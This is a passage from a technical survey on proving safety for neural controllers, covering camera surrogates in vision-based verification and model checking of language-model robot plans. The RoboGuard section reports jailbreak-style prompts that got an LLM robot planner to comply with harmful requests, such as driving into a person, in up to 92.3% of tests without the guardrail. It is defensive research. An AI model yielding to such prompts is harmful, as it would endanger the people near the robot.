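The control tasks in the first row of the table come closer to this. A small network marks a set of states as safe, and the tool has to prove that every state in the set meets the safety requirement and that the controller leads from each one to another state in the set. If both hold, a robot that starts in the set stays safe at every later step. The corridor robot's inequality *d* ≥ *v*(ε − *t*) works in the same way. Of the 12 networks, α,β-CROWN proved six safe and found counterexamples for the other six.

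A related set of 80 queries concerns whether a controller keeps a simulated drone stable. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all of them, and no other tool settled more than nine. A small network trained to imitate the drone's physics supplied the equations of motion, so the proofs apply to a real drone only as far as that network is accurate.

In both sets, the controller receives the state directly, as at most six numbers. A household robot has to work out the state from images, so a comparable proof would also need to specify which images the camera can produce in each state.

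## Modelling the camera so that images can enter a proof

For a robot that steers by camera, a safety proof also has to cover the images. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, write one cycle of such a robot as

$$s_{t+1} = f\big(s_t,\ C(P(s_t))\big)$$

This is the errand's closed loop without noise or disturbances, where *s* is the state, the camera *P* is the sensor function and the network *C* is the policy. Engineers have *C* because they trained it, and they can usually derive the dynamics *f* from physics. Nobody has a formula for *P*, because an image depends not only on the state but also on the weather, shadows, paint on the walls and dirt on the lens.

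A camera model that allows any array of pixels is too permissive to be useful in a proof. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) point out in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* that not every array is a valid image of the real world. Nearly all arrays look like static. The realistic ones cause even more trouble, because they include a clear picture of an empty road. The proof would have to cover the case where the camera produces that picture while a stopped car is 5 metres ahead, and no controller that relies on the camera could then avoid the car.

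A proof needs, for each state, the set of images the camera could produce. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) explains why this set is hard to define. The images of "a car 5 metres ahead" depend on what the car looks like, the weather and everything else on the road.

For the proof, engineers replace *P* with a sensor surrogate, which is a mathematical or learned model of the real camera. The proof then covers only the images that the surrogate allows.

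| Surrogate | What it allows in a given state | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric camera model | The one image that perspective gives | Light, weather, noise and any object the engineers did not draw |
| Bounded perception error | Any image for which the network's estimate stays within a set range | Images that push the estimate out of that range |
| Image generator | Every image it produces from a range of random inputs | Whatever it failed to learn |
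| Deterministic world model | One learned image | Any difference between two images of the same state |
| Stochastic world model with physical latents | One learned image for each value of a named condition, such as the height of the sun | Every condition that has no variable of its own |

### A taxiing aircraft and a braking car

Much of this research uses two simulated tasks. In the first, from Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, a light aircraft taxis down a runway at 5 metres a second. The state consists of its distance *p* from the centreline and the angle θ between the aircraft and the runway. Software shrinks the picture from a camera on the wing to 8 by 16 grey pixels, and a network estimates *p* and θ from them. The steering angle is then

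$$\phi = -0.74\,\hat{p} - 0.44\,\hat{\theta}$$

where the hats mark estimates. An aircraft that is parallel to the runway but 5 metres off the centreline steers 3.7 degrees back towards it. It must never get more than 10 metres from the centreline.

In the second task, a car approaches a stationary obstacle. The state is the distance *d*, up to 60 metres, and the speed *v*, up to 30 metres a second. Twenty times a second, one network estimates the distance from an image of 32 by 32 pixels and another chooses a braking command *u* between 0 and 1. With the constants that Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, give, the next state is

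$$d^+ = d - 0.05\,v, \qquad v^+ = v - 0.05\,(2.53 + 5.40\,u)$$

The car must stop before *d* reaches zero. At full braking it decelerates at 7.93 metres per second squared, which is too little to prevent a crash from about 31% of the states. With no braking command it still decelerates at 2.53 metres per second squared, so from about 39% of the states it stops in time whatever the network does. The images can affect whether it crashes only in the remaining 30%.

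### Drawing the scene with geometry

If the scene is simple enough, geometry gives an exact formula for *P*. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) models a landing aircraft whose camera records only the two edges of the runway, as a 16-by-16-pixel black-and-white image. A pixel is 1 if an edge passes through it and 0 otherwise.

Santa Cruz and Shoukry turn this camera into a ReLU network so that an ordinary verification tool can analyse it together with the controller. A ReLU network can't compute perspective exactly, because perspective divides a point's sideways distance by its distance ahead. They therefore describe the aircraft's position by where the ends of the runway lines appear in the image. The network then only has to test whether a line crosses one of a pixel's four sides, which depends on whether certain numbers have the same sign. Two non-zero numbers *a* and *b* have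 the same sign exactly when |*a* + *b*| = |*a*| + |*b*|, and |*x*| is ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), the small network from the previous section.

This network requires no training because its weights follow from the camera's measurements. It needs 68 units per pixel for each line, or about 35,000 units in total for both lines. Checking one region of states took 76 seconds on average. The grid has 4,096 regions, so a full check would take more than three and a half days at that rate.

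The formula is exact for an ideal camera and a runway made of two lines. Santa Cruz and Shoukry list the lack of image noise as a limitation, and a puddle or a skid mark would also produce an image that the model does not cover.

In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) handle scenes with several moving parts. Their method cuts the picture into objects, such as the two arms of a jointed pendulum, bounds how each object's pixels change as it turns or shifts, and then reassembles the picture. The bounds are sound, meaning that they cover every true image. The researchers warn that a set of images produced by a learned generator may leave some out. They tested the method on simple simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, in which a program draws the picture from a few shapes. Writing such a program for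 a family kitchen would be much harder.

### Bounding the estimate instead of the image

If the network only estimates something, such as a distance, engineers can leave the images out of the proof. In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021), Hsieh and colleagues replace the camera and the perception network with a set of possible estimates for each true value. A program learns the centre of each set from examples, then chooses a shape and size that keep the controller safe for every estimate in the set. A verification tool checks the control code. Hsieh and colleagues then measure how well the sets match the network's actual estimates.

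In the braking task, for example, a car at 10 metres a second needs 6.3 metres to stop and covers half a metre between images. If the controller brakes fully once the estimated distance falls to 8 metres, the car stops in time as long as the estimate is never more than 1.2 metres too high. This holds for any variation in the images, even one nobody has thought of, that keeps the error within this limit.

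But the limit on the estimate's error comes from measurements. The proof establishes that the car is safe if the estimate is accurate enough, and only tests on images can indicate whether it is. In a modular robot, such a limit can serve as the perception module's guarantee. A VLA goes from image to action without outputting a distance, so it has no distance estimate whose error could be limited.

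### A generator in place of the camera

Katz and colleagues modelled the camera with a conditional generative adversarial network. During training, a discriminator network learns to distinguish generated images from the training images, and a generator network learns to produce images that the discriminator misclassifies. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's state and two latent variables, which are numbers without a fixed meaning that account for differences between images of the same state, such as how much of a centreline dash is in view. Connecting the generator to the controller gives a single network with four inputs, whereas the controller alone has 128.

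The training images came from a 200-metre stretch of runway in a flight simulator. Katz and colleagues divided the states into 16,384 cells and used a verification tool to bound the steering angle in each. The aircraft provably stays on the runway from any starting position on it if its initial heading error is reasonably small. If that error is below 10 degrees, the aircraft gets near the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there.

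This holds only for images that the generator can produce, and a generator can miss many real images. One that Katz and colleagues rejected seemed to produce only images taken between the centreline dashes, so a proof that used it would have shown little about images with a dash in view. To find such gaps, they computed the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can produce. A distance of 1 could mean that a single pixel changed from white to black. The generator they chose came much closer to the training images than the rejected one.

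The test can't detect conditions missing from the training images, such as a wet surface or the next 200 metres of the runway. Chakraborty and Bansal treated position along the runway as a third state variable and found that the set of unsafe starting states depended strongly on it. They used a different network and larger images, but their result suggests that one 200-metre stretch may not represent the whole runway.

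Katz and colleagues trained the generator with latent variables between −1 and 1. After the first verification results, they noticed that values near the ends often produced unrealistic images, so they restricted the proof to values between −0.8 and 0.8. This was sensible because the real camera wouldn't produce those images. But the range determines what the proof covers, and nobody can say which light or weather corresponds to 0.8.

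### One image for each state

Geng and colleagues remove the latent variables. Their deterministic world model is a network that maps each state to a single image. ("World model" has a much narrower meaning here than in Guaranteed Safe AI.) They argue that latents without physical meaning need wide bounds, so the verifier must cover many images that the camera would never produce.

The training method concentrates on the parts of the image that affect the controller. It covers one patch at a time, measures how much the controller's action changes, and gives more weight to patches with a large effect. A second loss term penalises any difference between the controller's actions on the generated and original images.

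On four simulated tasks, this model reproduced the camera images more accurately than a generator with latents and gave bounds on STL robustness that were 1.9 to 69 times narrower. The bounds are narrower partly because they cover fewer conditions, since the model cannot represent changes such as a cloud passing over the sun.

Training the surrogate to suit the controller can also make its images less accurate. When Geng and colleagues gave the action term a very large weight, the actions stayed accurate, but the image error grew to as much as 10.8 times its original value. They note that such a model fits the given controller rather than the camera. They therefore used a small weight, but a new controller may still need a new surrogate, because it may react to parts of the image that the old controller ignored.

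### Sunlight as a variable

Akinwande and colleagues keep the latents but give them a physical meaning. Their surrogate for colour images of the braking task has one latent, the sun's altitude, which ranges from 0 to 90 degrees. A proof over this range covers every height of the sun above the horizon, to the extent that the surrogate is accurate.

The state determines the geometry of the picture, and the sun changes only its appearance. The network first builds a set of feature maps *h* from the state. It then adjusts each map by

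$$\big(1+\gamma(z)\big)\,h + \beta(z)$$

where *z* is the sun's altitude and γ and β are simple functions that the network learns. The same operation adjusts the colours of the finished image. All the operations are ones that standard verification tools can bound.

The surrogate network has 28,591 parameters and trains in about 30 seconds. Akinwande and colleagues recorded 240 drives in a driving simulator, each with a fixed sun altitude, and kept 50 for testing. On these, the surrogate scored 0.823 for structural similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. Cai and colleagues' generator, which has 3.86 million parameters, scored 0.489. The comparison probably favours the new surrogate, because it was given the correct sun altitude for each image. The generator's training data is also not public and may have come from different scenes.

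The proof lets the sun's altitude change freely at every step, so it covers even a jump from the horizon to overhead in a twentieth of a second. This makes the proof harder than necessary but doesn't make it unsound. The surrogate has no variable for rain, other traffic or a dirty lens, so the proof covers them only to the extent that they appeared in the training images.

### How the older method left 3,868 cells undecided

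Cai and colleagues set the baseline on the braking task with greyscale images. Their generator has four latents, each between −0.01 and 0.01. They divided the states into 10,000 cells of 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second and ran 5,000 simulations from each. In 3,463 cells, at least one simulation ended in a crash.

For the other cells they computed reachable sets, rounding the set outwards to whole cells after each step. At first this rounding kept the method from proving any cell safe, even with the car almost 60 metres from the obstacle and nearly stationary. Such a car moves at most 1.5 centimetres in one step, but that is enough to touch the next cell, and the method then counts all 60 centimetres of that cell as reachable. Over many steps, this extends the reachable set to the obstacle.

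Cai and colleagues therefore round less often. They join two or three copies of the generator, controller and dynamics into one network, and round only after the last copy. They proved 384 cells safe with two copies and 2,669 with three. Longer chains took too much time, so 3,868 cells remained undecided. The 2,669 cells are fewer than the roughly 3,900 from which the car would stop without any braking command, so the rounding still prevented proofs for some cells that simple arithmetic can settle.

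Slowing the controller to five actions a second also made the car much easier to analyse, though slightly more dangerous. The undecided share fell from 38.7% to 3.5%, while the number of unsafe cells rose by 4.4%.

### Deciding every cell

Akinwande and colleagues apply several methods to each cell, starting with the one that needs the least computation. In falsification, they sample starting states and latents and simulate each one. If a simulation ends in a crash and a more precise calculation confirms it, they mark the whole cell as unsafe, even though it may also contain safe states.

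Forward analysis starts from the cell and bounds the distance and speed after each step. The cell is safe if the upper bound on speed reaches zero while the lower bound on distance is still positive. If the bounds are too loose, the program adjusts their slopes or splits the cell. A symbolic analysis then joins several steps into one calculation, as the copies did in the older method.

Backward analysis starts from the crash and computes a set that is certain to contain every state from which the car could still crash in the time left. If no state from the forward analysis is in this set, the cell is safe. For example, forward analysis might show that after some seconds the car is at least 12 metres from the obstacle and moving at no more than 7 metres a second. Further forward steps would loosen these bounds. But a car at that speed stops within 10 metres even without a braking command,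 so it can't crash.

| Images and surrogate | Method | GPU-hours | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale, image generator | Cai and colleagues | 374 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Greyscale, image generator | Akinwande and colleagues | 1,043 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour, stochastic world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 550 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

On greyscale images, the newer procedure decided every cell, using the same generator as the older method. Backward analysis proved 3,774 cells safe and forward analysis 2,208. Tighter slopes and splitting added 551, and symbolic analysis added 3. About 1,030 of the 1,043 GPU-hours were spent on cells that the older method had left undecided. For this surrogate and this small task, the proof covers the whole loop from image to braking. For each safe cell, it holds for every starting state in the cell, every image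 the generator can produce from the allowed latents, and up to 238 steps of driving.

The colour result is unfinished, since Akinwande and colleagues had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided cells. They estimate that the whole task would take about 3,600 GPU-hours, or 150 days on one data-centre GPU. The procedure has decided over 80% of the cells, but many of those hardly depend on the images. If all the undecided cells lie in the 30% of states where the images matter, the procedure has decided only about two fifths of that 30%.

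The colour result also depends on a change to the controller. The original controller estimates the distance with an attention network, and Akinwande and colleagues replaced it with a convolutional one. They then compared three perception networks, allowing 10 GPU-hours for each:

| Perception network | Parameters | Mean distance error | Cells verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 38 cm | 120 |
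| Small attention network | 112,000 | 38 cm | 55 |
| Attention network of the original size | 1.73 million | 17 cm | 10 |

The most accurate network was the hardest to verify, so engineers may have to choose between better perception and a finished proof. Even the largest of the three networks is tiny compared with robot policies such as π0.5, which has about 1,900 times as many parameters.

Akinwande and colleagues also don't claim that their bounds account for every rounding error in the software that computes them. They record differences between two levels of precision, which helps to detect such errors but doesn't rule them out.

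### From the surrogate to a real camera

A proof about the surrogate carries over to the real camera if, in every state, each action that the controller might take on a real image is also one that it might take on a surrogate image. With ξ for the real conditions, such as light and weather, and *z* for the latents, this means

$$\{C(P(s,\xi)) : \xi \in \Xi\}\ \subseteq\ \{C(\hat{P}(s,z)) : z \in Z\}$$

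The images themselves don't have to match. A surrogate may draw the trees badly if the controller ignores trees.

None of these studies proves this condition for a learned surrogate. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces". Their frames also come from a simulator, which leaves one gap between the surrogate and the simulator and another between the simulator and a real street. Even the first gap is considerable, since the colour surrogate's pixels typically differ from the simulator's by about 30 of the 255 brightness steps. Whether that difference matters depends on how the controller reacts to it.

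Errors in the actions are therefore better evidence than errors in the pixels. Geng and colleagues found that the braking command, which ranges from 0 to 1, differed by an average of 0.025 between surrogate images and the corresponding simulator images. If engineers knew the largest possible difference, they could widen the range of actions by that amount at every step, and the proof would cover the simulator too. But an average doesn't limit the worst case. The network might miss the obstacle altogether in one image out of a thousand, and the difference for that image could be close to 1.

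Statistical methods can bound how often this happens. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) use data to bound the gap between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator, as a function of the state and the action. They treat the gap as a disturbance and design a controller that tolerates it, so that the controller meets its specification in the simulator with high confidence. They tested this on models of a small wheeled robot and a pendulum. A similar bound on the gap between a surrogate and a real camera would supply much of what is missing, but engineers would need many real images taken from exactly known states.

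A bound of this kind also depends on where the images came from. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) addresses this in two separate steps. It builds a model of perception from sample runs and derives a safety guarantee from it, then tests offline whether the guarantee still holds where engineers want to deploy the system. A car verified with images from a sunny town could fail this test in a snowy one.

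Modest guarantees require a manageable number of images. If 3,000 independent images all satisfy the condition, engineers can be 95% confident that at most about 1 in 1,000 images violates it. But a braking run can involve 238 images. If each independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of violating the condition, about one run in five would contain a violation. Most of these violations might be harmless, but the proof would not cover the runs that contain them.

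Another option is to use the simulator without a surrogate. Chakraborty and Bansal rendered an image for each of about a million states of the taxiing aircraft, on a 101 by 101 by 101 grid, and computed which states lead off the runway. The method works with large colour images and found failures near the edges of the runway, where little of the runway is in view. But it has images only at the grid points, so its result is approximate and could miss a failure between them.

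Counterexamples are easier to transfer than proofs. If the surrogate car crashes from a certain state, engineers can recreate that state in the simulator or on a test track. If the car crashes there too, the surrogate's accuracy no longer matters. Akinwande and colleagues cite evidence that failures found in learned world models also occur in real systems.

### What more state variables cost

Both tasks have only two state variables. If each variable is split into 100 divisions, a grid over two variables has 10,000 cells and a grid over four has 100 million. The greyscale result took about six minutes per cell on average. At that rate, the larger grid would take one data-centre chip roughly 1,200 years.

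Splitting only the cells that need it reduces this considerably. Geng and colleagues choose which variable to split by simulating the two halves and comparing the controller's actions, which accounts for variables that the current image doesn't show. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, for example, a single image doesn't show the cart's speed, but the speed affects the next images and therefore the next actions.

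Within 400 seconds on an ordinary processor, the method left 1% of the starting states undecided in one two-variable task and 4.3% in another. With four variables and 800 seconds, it left 8.2% undecided for the pole and 55.6% for a braking car. These proofs cover only 20 steps. The vision part caused most of the looseness in the larger cells, and between 83% and 96% of it in the largest cells tested. Tighter bounds on the networks would therefore let a tool use fewer, larger cells.

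The errand needs far more variables. Seven joint angles, the position and heading of the base, the position of the glass and the position of one person already make 15, even without speeds. A uniform grid would have 10³⁰ cells, and adaptive splitting alone is unlikely to reduce that to a manageable number.

None of these proofs covers a system that takes language instructions. The aircraft's goal is always to follow the centreline and the car's is always to stop, so engineers could fix the goal before starting the proof. For a robot that takes instructions, the formula would have to include the instruction as a second input to *C*.

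## Checking the plans of a language model

A household robot gets a new goal with every instruction. When a language model turns "bring me a glass of water" into a plan, engineers can check the plan before the robot moves. Whether this makes the errand safe depends on three separate claims:

- The plan satisfies a formal requirement.
- The formal requirement means what the person meant.
- The robot carries out the plan.

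Model checking shows only whether the plan satisfies the requirement. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents built around code, draws a similar boundary. Machines can check programs and formal specifications, but human intent, perception and the physical state of the world are not themselves code, although software can estimate and act on them.

### The errand as a planning problem

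A language model can express the errand as a planning problem, a temporal-logic formula or a program. The planning problem is the simplest of these to check. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) gives the standard definition:

$$\Pi = \langle S, A, \gamma, s_0, G\rangle$$

*S* is the set of states, *A* the set of actions, *s*₀ the starting state and *G* the set of goal states. The function γ takes a state and an action that is possible in it, and gives the next state. A plan is executable if each action is possible in the state reached from *s*₀ by the actions before it. It is valid if it also ends in a goal state.

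For the errand, a state might record which room the robot is in, whether it is holding the glass, whether the glass is full and whether the person has it. The robot can fill the glass only if it is in the kitchen and holding the glass. The goal is that the person has a full glass.

| Plan | Executable | Valid |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the kitchen, fill the glass, pick it up, go back, hand it over. | No, because the robot isn't holding the glass when it has to fill it. | No |
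| Go to the kitchen, pick up the glass, go back, hand it over. | Yes | No, because the glass is empty. |
| Go to the kitchen, pick up the glass, fill it, go back, hand it over. | Yes | Yes |

A short program can check a language model's plan by applying the actions in order. Engineers usually describe planning problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Many planning programs accept PDDL, so the language model only has to write the problem, and a planning program searches for a valid plan. But in the PDDL description, "pick up the glass" always works, so a robot following a valid plan can still drop the glass.

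### Plans that react to what the robot sees

A plan written as a program can respond to a person in the doorway, which a fixed list of steps can't do. *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning* (Yang, Ward and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to check such programs. GPT-4o-mini writes a Python program from a task and a list of the robot's functions. An algorithm converts the program into an automaton, a diagram of states and the possible transitions between them, in which every "if" or "while" becomes a branch. A second automaton represents the surroundings, in which every observation can change at every step. The model checker NuSMV then explores all combinations of the two.

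Suppose the errand has the rule that if the robot sees a person, it must not drive in the next step. With ○ for "at the next step", this is

$$\Box(\textit{person} \Rightarrow \bigcirc\,\neg\textit{drive})$$

The language model writes a program that looks for a person, stops if there is one, and then drives on. The model checker returns this counterexample:

| Step | Person in view | Command |
|---|---|---|
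| 1 | Yes | None yet |
| 2 | Yes | Stop |
| 3 | No | Drive |

The robot detects a person in step 2 and drives in step 3, which breaks the rule even though the person has just left. The program never checks again after stopping, so the robot would also drive if the person were still there. Replacing the "if" with a "while" fixes this, because the robot then drives only after a check finds nobody.

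Yang and colleagues found the same mistake in a generated program for turning right at a junction. In another case, a robot had to fetch a backpack from a lounge and was allowed to ask for help only if both a person and the backpack were there. In the counterexample, which few testers would think to try, a person answers "no" and leaves with the backpack, and the robot then asks the next person for it anyway.

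Checking a plan is easy compared with bounding the outputs of a large neural network, because the search itself takes little computation. A program with 50 states and 10 yes-or-no observations gives 50 × 1,024, or 51,200, combinations, which a computer can explore almost instantly.

Engineers can get better plans by adding a correct example to the prompt or by training the language model on programs that passed the check. After training on 100 such programs, the model's programs satisfied each of three driving rules almost every time. A single example in the prompt worked equally well. For two other robots with different rules, the same training raised the share of correct programs by 30% on average. Every new program still needs its own check, because training only makes it more likely to pass.

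The driving rule counts steps, not time. If "drive to the kitchen" is one command that takes ten seconds, a person can appear after two seconds and the robot can keep driving at them for the other eight without breaking the rule. Yang and colleagues check only prohibitions, which the model of the surroundings suits better than goals. The model lets any observation change or stay the same forever, so somebody might block the doorway for good, and no plan would then satisfy "eventually *delivered*".

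The paper also gives a theorem for joining plans. According to the theorem, if two plans each satisfy a rule and the transition between them doesn't break it, the combined plan satisfies it too. This is true for rules about one step or two successive steps, which include every rule in the experiments, but the theorem as stated is too general. Suppose the robot may pour water into the glass at most once. Two plans that each pour once both satisfy the rule, and the robot isn't pouring at the transition, but the combined plan pours twice and overfills the glass.

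### Writing rules for the scene at hand

The rule "avoid hazardous areas" may rule out the hall today and the kitchen tomorrow, so engineers can't write its formula in advance. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) use a second language model to write it. Their system, RoboGuard, starts from three rules in English: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas. The second model receives these rules and the robot's current map of regions and objects, but not the user's instruction, so the wording of an instruction can't weaken the rules. If the map shows a spill in the hall, the model might write □¬ *goto(hall)*.

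Another program turns the formula into an automaton and runs the plan through it, command by command. If the automaton finishes in an accepting state, the robot carries out the plan. Otherwise, RoboGuard drops the whole plan and uses only the safety formula. In the errand example, the robot might then stay where it is and not deliver the water.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the resulting plan satisfies the safety formula no matter what the planner proposed. They add that safety therefore depends on whether the formula matches what the designer means by safe.

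Tests of RoboGuard covered seven harmful behaviours, such as blocking an emergency exit or driving into a person, in simulated offices and outdoor areas. Prompts designed to make the planner cooperate succeeded in up to 92.3% of tests without RoboGuard and in 2.3% with it. When the harmful request was made directly, without such a prompt, the planner complied in 1.3% of tests without RoboGuard. With RoboGuard running, the robot still completed all ten safe tasks. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped every harmful request.

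The automaton provably enforces whatever formula it receives, so the remaining failures occurred when the second model failed to write a suitable one, for example because it had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. When Ravichandran and colleagues prevented this model from reasoning step by step before writing, unsafe plans in the office tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. The experiments used GPT-4o, and a newer model would probably miss fewer rules.

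### From a sentence to a formula

RoboGuard translates standing rules, but the goal of the errand comes from the user's own sentence. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments*, split that translation into three parts in a system called Lang2LTL. Take the instruction "go to the store on Main Street, but only after the bank". GPT-4 picks out the phrases that refer to places. The system then matches each phrase to an entry on the map by comparing numerical representations of their meaning. Finally, a smaller language model translates "go to A, but only after B" into

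$$\Diamond A \ \wedge\ (\neg A\ \mathcal{U}\ B)$$

and the system puts the places back in. Because this model sees only letters, it doesn't have to learn place names, and Lang2LTL can work in a new city without retraining.

In 21 cities new to it, the system found and matched the places with about 98% accuracy at each step, but it got the complete formula right for only 81.8% of instructions. Most errors therefore probably came from translating the sentence pattern. Accuracy was lower still for kinds of formula missing from the training data, and only 49.4% on an older set of instructions written by crowd workers.

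Liu and colleagues also connected Lang2LTL to a planning program on a four-legged robot. The combined system handled 52 instructions correctly, including 12 that the planner rejected as impossible to satisfy. Code as Policies, a method in which a language model writes the robot's program directly, gave acceptable results for 23 of the 52. The comparison may favour Lang2LTL, because the 52 seem to be only its successes. Liu and colleagues mention further instructions that it mistranslated.

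*AutoTAMP* (Chen, Arkin and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 to translate an instruction into a formula in signal temporal logic. If the formula is malformed, a simple checker sends the error back to GPT-4. A planning program then computes a trajectory that satisfies the formula, an approach that Tumova and colleagues call formal synthesis. To find errors of meaning, GPT-4 reads a list of the places on the trajectory and when it reaches them, and judges whether they fit the instruction. If they don't, GPT-4 rewrites the formula.

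| Simulated task (GPT-4) | Best result with GPT-4 as planner | Formula, no correction | Syntax corrected | Syntax and meaning corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House, no deadline | 92% | 43.5% | 59.5% | 82.5% |
| House, with a deadline | 49% | 42% | 59% | 82% |
| Rooms with keys and doors | 0% | 42.7% | 70% | 87.7% |
| Team collecting ingredients | 17% | 85% | 94% | 100% |
| Team of rovers | 0% | 46% | 67% | 79% |
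| Team passing a narrow gap | 47% | 95% | 95% | 100% |

GPT-4 is long outdated, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but the comparison between columns is still informative. Formulas helped most where deadlines, geometry or the order of actions mattered. In the house without a deadline, direct planning did better because the task was easy and translating it into a formula could introduce errors. Chen and colleagues report that incorrect translation caused most of the failures of their own method. The planner also had exact knowledge of every room's shape and position, which a robot in an unfamiliar flat doesn't have. *T3 Planner* (2025) is a later self-correcting system of this type.

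### Measuring translation errors

*Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) tested newer language models on PlanBench, a benchmark of valid and invalid plans described in words. Each language model wrote a NuSMV model of the plan, including every action's preconditions and effects, and a formula requiring that the goal eventually hold. NuSMV then checked whether the plan was valid. For comparison, the researchers also asked each language model directly whether the plan was valid.

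| Model and method | No verdict | Correct verdicts among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, model checking | 34.6% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 0% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5, model checking | 6.9% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5, asked directly | 0% | 99.6% |

GPT-5 usually wrote well-formed formal models of the plans, which GPT-4o often failed to do. But both were more accurate when they answered directly whether a plan was valid, and GPT-5 took a third of the time that way. The model checker checks only the formal model, so its verdict on the plan is wrong if the language model has left out a precondition. For a robot, accepting an invalid plan is worse than rejecting a valid one. About 1 in 180 of the plans that passed GPT-5's formal check was invalid.

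The formal check is still useful because a formal model and a counterexample can show an engineer exactly where a plan fails, while a direct answer gives the engineer nothing to inspect. The formal check might also do better on plans too long for a language model to follow reliably, but these tests used a simplified task and don't establish whether it does.

A correct verdict also doesn't prove that the translation was correct, so the 95.9% is not the share of correct translations. If the formula for the errand mistakenly allows an empty glass, a plan that delivers a full one still correctly passes. Ramani and colleagues found that some of the models GPT-5 produced passed verification without fully reflecting the original plan, and they leave accuracy of meaning to future work.

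Acceptance by a planning program is even weaker evidence, because the program will accept any well-formed goal. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) therefore separately checks whether the tools accept each of GPT-5.5's problem files and whether the file matches the benchmark's version in structure and, where possible, in meaning.

A more direct test compares the translation φ with a reference formula φ* that a person has written. The two are equivalent if no sequence of events τ satisfies exactly one of them:

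$$\nexists\,\tau:\ \tau \models (\varphi \wedge \neg\varphi^*) \vee (\neg\varphi \wedge \varphi^*)$$

Tools can decide whether two formulas in linear temporal logic mean the same thing. Liu and colleagues used one to make sure that the formulas in their hardest tests differed in meaning from those in training. The same comparison shows when a translation is correct, even if it is written differently from the reference.

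The reference used to check a plan can also be wrong. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of failed robot runs in which about a quarter involved a faulty success condition. Either the condition wasn't in the instruction, or a predicate (a statement the software evaluates as true or false) contradicted it. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* instead starts with formal problems and has GPT-5 describe them in words. The formal version, which the tested system never sees, determines whether the plan is valid. This gives every task a precise answer, but GPT-5's description may leave something out.

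### Asking the user and comparing translations

A new instruction in someone's kitchen comes with no reference formula to check the translation against, but the person who gave it is usually there to ask. If the map shows two branches of the same coffee chain, Lang2LTL picks one at random. Liu and colleagues suggest that the robot should ask which one the user means.

Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models for Logistics Operations*, built an agent for air cargo that confirms the user's intent before it plans. The agent compares the request with labelled examples to estimate how likely it is to have understood the goal. If the estimate is too low, the agent asks a question, such as whether to minimise cost or time. A small model identified the goal with 96% accuracy after fine-tuning on 100 examples, up from 73% before.

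These figures don't show how much the questions helped. The study measures accuracy only on requests that the agent was confident enough to accept without asking, and much of the gain came from fine-tuning. The test also gave the agent only three goals to choose from: look something up in a database, change the database, or solve a planning problem. An agent that correctly chooses "solve a planning problem" may still send the cargo to the wrong airport. In the errand example, this would be like knowing that the user wants something fetched but not what.

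Engineers could also sample several translations of one instruction into logical formulas and compare them, though none of these studies measures how well that works. Suppose one translation of "bring me a glass of water" requires the person to have the glass, and another also requires the glass to be full. The equivalence tool would find a sequence of events that satisfies only the first, such as the robot delivering an empty glass. The robot could then ask whether an empty glass would do, and the user could answer without knowing any logic.

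Agreement between translations is weaker evidence, because the same model may make the same omission every time. Ten identical formulas might all allow the robot to fill the glass from a flower vase. Asking for clarification has a similar limit, since an agent confident in a wrong interpretation has no reason to ask.

### When the robot departs from its own plan

Some VLAs write a plan in words before they act. Wu, Li and colleagues (*Do What You Say*, 2025) trained one that alternates between writing the next step and moving a simulated arm. On ten long tabletop tasks of the kind it had trained on, its written plans were correct in every test. Most of its failures came from the movements. In one, the plan was to pick up a can of alphabet soup, but the gripper took the cream cheese.

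A model checker would have correctly approved that plan, but the written step influences the movements without determining them. The network learned to reproduce the text and movements in its examples, but the training objective did not directly reward movements for achieving the written step.

To reduce the mismatch, Wu and colleagues sample ten possible action sequences for each step and simulate the outcome of each. GPT-4o then compares the predicted final image with the written step, and the robot carries out the first sequence that GPT-4o accepts. On familiar tasks, the method succeeded in 94% to 97% of runs, and its success rate stayed above 91% when the researchers reworded the instructions. With a new camera angle and background, the rate fell to 45%, still more than 17 percentage points above the next-best method. On new combinations of familiar skills, the method improved on earlier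 ones by up to 15%.

These results probably overstate what a real robot would achieve. The predictions came from copies of the same simulator, so they were about as accurate as predictions can be. A real robot would need a learned model or a detailed digital copy of the kitchen. Choosing among ten sequences also doesn't help if all ten are wrong.

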